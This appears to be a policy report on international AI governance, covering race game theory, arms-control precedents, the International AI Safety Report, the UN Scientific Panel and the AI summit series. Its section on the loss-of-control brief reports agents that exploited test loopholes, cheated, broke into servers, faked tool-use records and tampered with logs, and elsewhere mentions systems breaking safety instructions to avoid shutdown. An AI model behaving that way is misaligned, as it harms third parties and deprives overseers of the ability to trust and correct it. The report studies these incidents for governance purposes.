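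*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the stakes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Suppose that developing AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a cautious country has a one-in-four chance of beating a country that accelerates. If both are cautious, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8, minus its share of the damage that reckless development may do to everyone. If that share is below 2, the country does better by accelerating, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, the race is a stag hunt, and mutual caution can last.

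More generally, the dividing line is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* is the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second and *x* the cautious country's chance of winning. In a version with repeated rounds, cooperation is also harder when AGI might arrive soon. If it probably won't arrive in the next round, the everyday returns from steady development count for more than the final prize.

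In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of such a powerful system would also threaten the state that built it, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

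Katzke and Futerman therefore think cooperation can work even if verification is far from perfect. In the stag hunt above, if mutual restraint were worth 10 to each state instead of 4, A would need to be only about 22% sure that B would restrain itself before doing the same. But they assume that leaders see the dangers clearly and believe their rivals do too. They also limit the argument to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones.

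The undated forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, bases the argument on the ratio of a catastrophe's harm to the benefit of winning. If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the race becomes a stag hunt once the winner's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it would be 99 times as large, a 1% chance is enough. A commenter objected that leaders may value winning much more highly than these ratios imply, for instance if they hope superintelligence will let them live almost forever.

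Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find room for both games. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and ask how bad a loss of control would have to be, compared with the benefit of a safe victory, before a state chose to pause. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

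- **Below about 1.6 times the benefit:** both states race.
- **Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times:** each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- **Above about 8.9 times:** each pauses whatever the other does.

When the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the formulas don't support a ban under all assumptions. A state that is well behind and fears losing more than catastrophe may race while the leader pauses.

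Most of this disagreement is about how leaders see the danger, and a scientific panel can influence that view. If a panel persuades both governments that the shared risk is high, it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without changing the technology. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

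Governments can't be sure which game their rival thinks it is playing, and one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A state that relies on trust in a prisoner's dilemma gets the worst possible payoff, while a state that insists on inspections in a stag hunt mostly wastes some money and effort. Governments therefore have good reason to include verification when in doubt, and Abraham and colleagues think it helps in both games.

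Inspectors who can confirm that a state is complying may also learn its military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. A government that demands too much access can destroy an agreement that would have survived on trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because cheaters would find it harder to build a large lead, as long as nobody can compromise the checks.

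A government can also address parts of the problem separately. *GT-HarmBench* treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Rivals that can't yet agree on a limit might still agree to secure their models against theft if each sees the other doing it.

### Membership, forum, speed and institution

An agreement with many members usually requires less of each, because negotiators weaken the text until the most reluctant state accepts it. The September call is only for UN members to "explore" a new institution, while the Paris Declaration, with fewer governments, contains a more specific promise on shutdown mechanisms.

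The right number of members depends on who could ruin the agreement by staying out. An incident channel between two rivals needs only those two. A limit on training frontier models needs the United States and China, and probably the countries that supply the chips. A rule against the misuse of open-weight models needs almost everyone. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder as more states gain the ability to race, so waiting for a larger group may be a mistake.

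A small club of countries can start with demanding terms and attract new members later by offering benefits such as access to chips. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposes such a club in "Chips for Peace". Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to countries that stay out. Hatz (2025) warns in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, that such clubs can deepen the divide between countries that have the technology and those that don't. A government with no frontier developer may reasonably ask why it should obey rules it had no part in writing.

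The UN includes these governments, but its agenda is very broad. InfoCom reported that Støre regards the G7 and G20 as more focused places to advance the talks and wants both to do more. The G20 has an important advantage for setting a limit on frontier AI because China and the United States are both members, whereas the G7 doesn't include China.

Agreements with more legal force also generally take longer to reach. Officials can agree on a contact list in weeks, while a treaty may take years and be out of date by the time it enters into force. Governments can pursue both, however. In the role-playing exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players had the best chances of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and eventually agreed treaties with strict verification. Even then, the organisers usually rolled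 dice to decide how the game ended, because a perfectly kept agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone will find out how to make the technology safe.

Governments can give a new institution the right staff and powers from the start, but they first have to negotiate its budget, voting rules and location. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it came into being in 1957. A delay that long, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, would last until 2026. An existing body can start sooner, but its members bring their old disputes, and it may have few people who understand frontier models.

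### Three precedents

Both Støre and Stubb have compared the institution they want to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the terms of the game, the IAEA provides detection by sending inspectors to check that states aren't secretly making nuclear weapons. It has 178 member states and a 35-seat board, with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency has no power to impose a penalty itself.

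That arrangement would work badly for a limit on frontier AI. The United States and China, the states that inspectors would most need to check, can both veto Security Council action. The IAEA avoids part of this problem because its compulsory inspections fall mainly on states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily. Trained models would also be harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because someone can copy a model onto a few hard drives. Even nuclear inspectors missed the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites.

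Nuclear history suggests that timing affects whether rivals accept international controls. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study that Hatz reviews. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. China would probably reject an American plan that froze it in second place in AI, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

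The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case. Nearly every country takes part. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which made staying out costly, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. Members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list without ratifying the treaty again. AI negotiators could borrow that procedure for capability thresholds, which will need frequent changes.

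But manufacturers could switch to substitutes for the banned chemicals, often at a reasonable cost, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell. Cheating was also easier to detect than an unauthorised training run would be, because the chemicals end up in the air. Scientists used air samples to trace a rise in illegal emissions in the 2010s to eastern China.

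Civil aviation shows that common standards can work without a world regulator. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which Ho and colleagues cite as a precedent, sets the standards, and each state certifies its own airlines and aircraft. A state can refuse entry to planes from a country whose safety checks fall short, a simple and effective penalty because airlines lose business when they can't land.

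Unlike airlines, AI developers can serve users in a country without physical access to it. They can reach those users over the internet, and a government can't easily block an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Aviation standards also rest on decades of accident investigations, while the evidence on the worst AI risks is still thin. Most importantly, countries want compatible aviation rules because planes from one country have to land in another. Aviation is therefore a useful model for common testing standards, but a poor one for stopping an AI race.

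### A guide for three kinds of state

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of state, though some states fit more than one column.

| Decision | State with frontier developers | State with a strong testing institute | State with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Give a scientific panel access to developers' evidence | Lend the panel staff and share test results | Nominate experts and ask the panel about local risks |
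| Incompatible standards | Help agree on tests and require developers to take them | Lead the technical network and publish methods | Adopt shared methods and train a few specialists |
| Misunderstanding between rivals | Open a direct channel with the main rival | Help identify the cause of an incident | Name an official to receive warnings; offer a neutral venue |
| Incentive to race | Negotiate a binding limit with verification | Develop checks that both rivals could accept | Build support for a limit and use any leverage over markets or chips |
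| Where to begin | Talks with the rival, then a small club | Technical network, then the G7 or G20 | UN and regional groups |
| Mistake to avoid | Relying on a limit that nobody can check | Treating access to models as authority over developers | Joining more initiatives than its officials can follow |

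## Agreeing on the evidence

A scientific panel can change how rival governments see the dangers of AI only if those governments trust the people who write its reports. Governments have two main sources of such reports. Britain commissions the *International AI Safety Report* from a team of independent researchers, and the UN General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

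### From mandate to publication

Governments first agree on a mandate that defines what the experts will and won't assess. Leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI. The General Assembly set up the UN Panel in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The Panel's yearly reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cover only non-military AI, according to its press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). Excluding military AI probably made the resolution easier to pass, but it prevents the Panel from assessing the uses of AI that rival governments fear most in each other.

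Neither group recommends policies, so a government can accept that models sometimes behave differently during testing without also having to accept a plan for licensing them.

Governments then choose the experts. For the 2026 edition of the Report, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) each nominated an adviser. The advisers gave "technical feedback only" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a separate team of over 30 people wrote the Report. At the UN, the Secretary-General proposed 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly approved the list. They serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments.

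The Report's writers sent early drafts to outside specialists. They then sent a complete draft to the government-nominated advisers, senior researchers, civil-society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate. A government could point out a mistake or ask for gentler wording, but neither governments nor developers could insist on changes. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text.

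The UN Panel makes the final decision on its own findings and does not need UN approval for them. UN officials support the Panel but do not direct its scientific work. The General Assembly met on 19 June 2026 for a briefing on the Panel, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), but member states had no right to edit the report published twelve days later.

Publication commits governments to very little. The Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. When a news article lists a country as a "backer", the country has usually nominated an adviser, which does not mean it accepts the findings.

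### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, after an interim version in May 2024. The full report drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations (Ali, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*).

By October Bengio had decided that a yearly report was too slow, so he began to publish shorter "Key Updates". The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered new capabilities and their risks, and explained that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. The second, in November, covered safeguards and warned that nobody could be sure how well many of them worked.

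The second full edition came out in early February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Its main findings include:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.
- Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
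- Security analyses by AI companies showed criminals and state-associated groups using AI in real cyberattacks.
- Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, and to exploit loopholes in tests.
- Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts were still voluntary.

The finding about tests is awkward for governments that want to base agreements on them. A testing institute might approve a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

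Bengio and his colleagues mainly handle disagreement by setting out the range of views. In the first edition, they reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. In the second, they describe three plausible paths to 2030, in which progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically. They also include scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters.

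The contributors disagree among themselves too. The 2026 edition's senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. The report gives no probability of disaster that both men accept.

The United States supported the first edition of the Report but not the second. The blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (Equitable Futures) says that Bengio confirmed this. American officials had commented on drafts, and their reason for not supporting the final version is unclear. The number of countries and organisations nominating advisers fell only from 33 to 32, so no other government seems to have followed. China remained involved. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and MIT still helped to write the Report, so the loss of American support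 was mostly political. Finland and Norway, which led the September call, did not nominate advisers either, although the EU did.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

A group of experts advising the Secretary-General proposed a UN panel in September 2024. They modelled it on the UN's climate panel, as The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created the Panel a year later without a vote.

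States disagreed openly in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour, as did most American allies. Guterres welcomed the result because it would let states take part on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity", according to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*.

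The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and no country may have more than two. This makes the Panel more representative, but it also limits the United States and China, which lead in AI, to four seats combined.

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa told reporters that members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Even so, they concluded that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and noted that systems in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. They also found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

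The consensus rule makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it can also delay a warning. The Panel calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the Panel as saying that by the time there is enough evidence for a decision, it may be too late to make one. Members who wait for broad agreement will sometimes make the dilemma worse.

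The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the Panel's evidence. The UN convened all 193 member states for the Dialogue's first session, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the preliminary report came out, so delegations had little time to study it.

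If every state had spoken for five minutes, the speeches alone would have taken 16 hours. A meeting like this can show which governments share a concern and give small states a hearing, but nobody could negotiate a detailed agreement there. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*, a notice of the Panel's report. The Panel's next yearly report should inform that session.

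### The brief on loss of control

The Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day before the General Assembly's main debate began. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines the Hugging Face breach and related activity in OpenAI's training and tests between May and July. It draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research.

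An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the question, and developers can often fix this by making the system more competent. A capable agent may instead pursue a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, which the Panel calls misalignment. More competence can make this problem worse, because the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Training can produce such goals. Developers usually reward a model for a high score, so it may learn to get the score without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). The Panel concluded that OpenAI's agents had worked together toward a goal that nobody had assigned, cheating on the test and hiding the evidence.

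In the Panel's view, the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity had failed. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's list of weak points: "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". The more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better cybersecurity may not be enough, because a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. Stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

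The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. It describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but makes no recommendations. It gives a good reason for sharing incident reports across borders: no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

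The evidence for deliberate concealment is fairly strong. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained faked records of agents using software tools, and that around one in five agents looked into tampering with their own records. But a few agents refused to join the attack, and trying to disguise the cheating did not raise the agents' scores. Governments can't judge how common such behaviour is from one incident at one company.

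The agents broke into real servers, but they started from a test with reduced safeguards. Bengio was therefore only partly right when he said in the press release that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

### Comparison with the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN, is the usual standard for such work. It has operated since 1988 and has 195 member governments.

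| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN Panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Chair leads the writing team; governments nominate advisers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau of scientists selects them |
| Who has the last word | The Chair | The Panel | Governments approve the summary line by line |
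| Pace | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Full assessment every five to seven years |
| Disagreement | Range of expert views | Broad consensus needed for a finding | Standard terms for confidence and likelihood |

The two AI bodies are much faster than the IPCC. The Panel published its brief two months after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. In December 2015, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming. They received it in October 2018, which was quick for the IPCC.

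AI experts could not wait that long. The UN Panel estimates that the length of task AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. If the Report's half-hour figure was right in February 2026 and grew at that rate, it would reach between about 100 minutes and four hours a year later. Over a six-year cycle it would double at least ten times, making the original figure useless.

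The IPCC is slow partly because governments must approve its summary for policymakers. Delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence until nobody objects, and the scientists must agree that every change is consistent with the full report. This approval is useful because governments find it awkward to dispute sentences in treaty talks that they have already accepted.

But approval also lets governments remove what they dislike. At a session in Berlin in 2014, they deleted a summary's figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, although these stayed in the full report. Under IPCC rules, the United States could have held up the 2026 AI Safety Report or bargained over its wording. Instead, it could only withhold its support, which did not change the text. The drawback of this arrangement is that no government has accepted the findings, including that of the United States, whose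 developers lead the field.

### Objections

Some governments may wonder why they need two reports. In 2026 Bengio and his colleagues tried to reduce the overlap, partly to complement the UN Panel's work, by limiting the Report to risks at the frontier and dropping subjects such as bias, copyright and environmental impact. But seven months later the Panel published a brief on loss of control, which has its own section in the Report. A second opinion would still be valuable, but it is less independent when Bengio leads both groups.

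The co-chairs' public positions are a problem for the Panel's reputation for neutrality. Both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* before the Assembly appointed the Panel, and Bengio has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. A government that opposes such limits can reasonably ask whether the co-chairs will weigh the evidence fairly. The best reply is that neither of them decides alone, since a finding needs broad agreement among 40 people from 37 countries. Still, the Panel would have been harder to accuse of bias if it had a co-chair known for doubting the extreme risks.

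The Assembly's role in appointing members also raises the suspicion that states will pick loyal experts. Members are recruited through an open call and serve in a personal capacity, which offers some protection, but a government can still pressure a scientist who lives under its rule. Governments don't approve the text, which helps because a state would have to influence many members instead of objecting in a plenary.

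Even with yearly reports and shorter briefs, the experts will often be behind, because peer review and reaching agreement take time. A government facing an attack this week needs its own specialists or a call from another government. Reports are more useful for slower decisions, such as which dangers a treaty should cover.

The dependence on developers' data is harder to fix. The Panel found that existing safety tools often rely on limited test data that companies choose to disclose. The Panel's own brief had the same weakness, because METR's investigators, though unpaid, depended on OpenAI's data. Hugging Face provided a partial check because it had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. Most failures inside a company have no outside victim who could provide such a check.

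Guterres's invitation to developers and testing institutes may bring in more evidence, and joint tests by several governments could produce evidence that no company controls. But the Panel can't make a company hand anything over. Only the governments with authority over the developers can do that, and the government with authority over most of them voted against the Panel's membership.

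## Hosting or joining a summit

Leaders at the Bletchley Park summit asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and governments and companies have made many of their promises about frontier AI at summits. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the four meetings in the main series, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. None of the four produced a binding agreement. A host mainly sets a deadline for governments and companies to decide what they will promise in public.

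### What the host decides

The host chooses the subject and usually puts it in the title. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, France an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. The host also chooses the format. South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit of May 2024 largely by video, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Meeting by video kept the series going at low cost only six months after the Bletchley summit.

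Deciding whom to invite is more delicate, but a host can include a rival in the general discussion and still leave it out of the sensitive parts. Sunak (2023), then Britain's prime minister, recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that some people had told him not to invite China, and others that he would never reach an agreement with it. China came and signed the declaration. Sunak also announced an agreement on testing new models before release, with companies and a group of "like-minded governments" that did not include China.

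Companies are worth inviting to a summit because they can make promises about their own models that no government can make for them. They also have an interest in keeping those promises vague, and a host that wants famous executives on stage is in a weak position to press them to be specific.

The host's officials write the declaration and send drafts to other governments well before the leaders arrive. Before the New Delhi summit, EU governments received a revised draft, Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The Indian drafters had left a blank for the number of countries taking part because they did not yet know who would accept the wording.

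If the guests can't agree on a point, the host can put it in a chair's summary, which nobody else has to sign. Britain published one at Bletchley as well as the declaration (UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023)). A summary can be franker than a declaration, but it commits only the host.

### What a joining state decides

A state that receives the draft can ask for changes, refuse to sign, or sign with or without publishing its own explanation. It can also endorse the text after the summit has ended, as Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did with the New Delhi Declaration.

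Even a signature without legal force can need formal approval at home. On 4 February 2025, EU officials asked the member states' ambassadors to approve the Paris summit statement as a non-binding instrument and to vote in writing (Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025)). The vote opened the next day and, after two extensions, closed on 6 February with every delegation in favour (Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025)). The summit began four days later. A government that wants to change a summit text therefore has to speak up weeks before the summit, because by the opening day many other governments will already have given their delegates instructions.

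The cost of refusing is political, and it depends on who else refuses and whether the state gives a good reason.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Shared description of the risks; scientific report; testing agreement with companies |
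| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Safety commitments by companies; plan for a network of testing institutes |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; projects on energy and the environment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, with three more countries later | Yes | Yes | Seven areas of voluntary cooperation; investment announcements |

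Every country represented at Bletchley signed the declaration, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns (10 Downing Street's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023)). The declaration required nothing specific, but the American and Chinese governments had agreed to the same description of the danger.

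On the first day in Seoul, a smaller group of leaders signed a declaration (the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024)). On the second day, a larger group of ministers recognised that a frontier model might become able "to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. Chinese officials took part in person that day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but China did not join the ministers' statement.

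France invited far more people to Paris, with participants from over 100 countries, and broadened the agenda well beyond safety. The summit's statement covers digital divides, open models, jobs and the environment, and applies only to civilian AI (Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)). The head of the International Energy Agency announced an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use, and France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. ThePrint counted 58 countries among the signatories just after the summit, and Climate Action later counted 61, probably because some signed late.

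The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said it agreed with much of the text but found it too unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. The United States gave no detailed objection to the text, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that worrying about safety would not win the future. France could hardly have satisfied both, since a tougher section on security might have brought Britain in but would have given Vance more to object to.

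The declaration from India's summit a year later had wider support. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that it was released late on a Saturday, a day later than most people had expected, and that both the United States and China had endorsed it. Britain also signed. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the initial count as 86 countries and two international organisations, although many headlines said 88 countries.

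The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, which India called "chakras". One covers secure and trustworthy AI, and most of the others cover access, growth, skills and science. The principles are voluntary (CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026)). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put more emphasis on investment and claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments (NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026)).

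Bletchley and New Delhi are the only summits where both the United States and China signed the joint text. At Bletchley they described a danger, and at New Delhi they welcomed shared benefits, but neither text limited what their developers could do. A long list of signatures that includes both countries may therefore be a sign that the text requires nothing of them.

Safety lost ground partly because the later hosts had other priorities. France wanted investment and a place for its own developers, and India wanted poorer countries to gain from AI. Their guests mostly shared these priorities. A country with no frontier developer and few data centres may reasonably worry more about being left out than about losing control of advanced AI. The safety agenda also lost a strong supporter when the US government changed between the Seoul and Paris summits.

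The emphasis has since moved back to safety. In November 2026, President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and online and asked for public and independent assessment of models, shared alerts after serious incidents and more responsibility for developers, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Libnanews reported that non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory. Macron had also hosted the February 2025 summit, which had a much longer guest list and a broader subject.

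### The Seoul commitments

The most specific promises in the series came from companies. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

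Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one
- not develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds
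- give people inside the company responsibility for all this, with enough resources
- tell the public how it was carrying out the promises, and explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing risks

They had to publish a safety framework, a document setting out these thresholds and procedures, by the Paris summit in February 2025.

The fourth promise is less drastic than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Suppose a company writes that it will stop if a model gives "significant" help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If tests show that novices get 30% further with the model than without it, the company can decide that 30% is not significant. No other signatory has agreed to check, and the promise of openness has exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

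It is fairly easy to check whether companies met the deadline. In March 2025, a month after it passed, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories missing from METR's list included Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. xAI had published only a draft.

The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria cover how well each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how well it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

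The criteria require more than the Seoul text does, so a company could get these low marks without breaking its commitments. But one of the common gaps affects a central commitment, the promise to stop at a threshold. Most companies had not specified the level of capability at which they would pause development, and the promise means little without it.

A framework also describes only what a company plans to do. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety information about it weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. Both positions were arguable because the commitments set no deadline for publishing test results.

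Researchers have measured more systematically whether companies kept an older set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model files from theft, the average was only 17%. Some companies may have had good security they didn't disclose, so this method probably underrates them, but a government relying on public promises also sees only what companies disclose.

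### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

On 30 October 2023, before the first summit opened, G7 leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. It came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of talks begun under Japan's G7 presidency. The code lists 11 actions for developers, such as testing models before release, reporting their limitations, sharing information about incidents and protecting model files. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the code among the existing promises on which the Seoul commitments built.

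The code had no system for showing who was following it until February 2025, when the OECD launched a reporting framework. Companies fill in a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and tell users about them, and the OECD publishes the answers. It published the first round in April 2025, with answers from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

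The OECD doesn't score or audit the answers, so there is no compliance rate to compare with the Seoul figures. A reader can find out that a company claims to use outside testers, but not whether the testers found anything or whether the company acted on it. Because everyone answers the same questions, an analyst can easily compare two companies' answers, which is difficult with safety frameworks that each company organises in its own way. The questionnaire is also cheap for a government to support, and a ministry with no testing staff can use the answers to decide what to ask a supplier.

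### Would it have happened anyway?

People who think summits achieve little can point out that a company that misses a deadline or a state that ignores a declaration faces no penalty. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that governments would obviously have to add regulation.

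The summit texts have also become blander as more countries have taken part. The Bletchley text, with 28 countries, referred to "catastrophic" harm, while a later one, with 86, referred to "welfare for all". The subject of the summits also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the blandness came from the need to get more countries to agree and how much from the host's choice of subject. The Bletchley text used fairly strong language even though both China and the United States took part.

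Defenders of the summits credit them with new testing institutes, a scientific report and company frameworks. Some of these would probably have existed without any summit.

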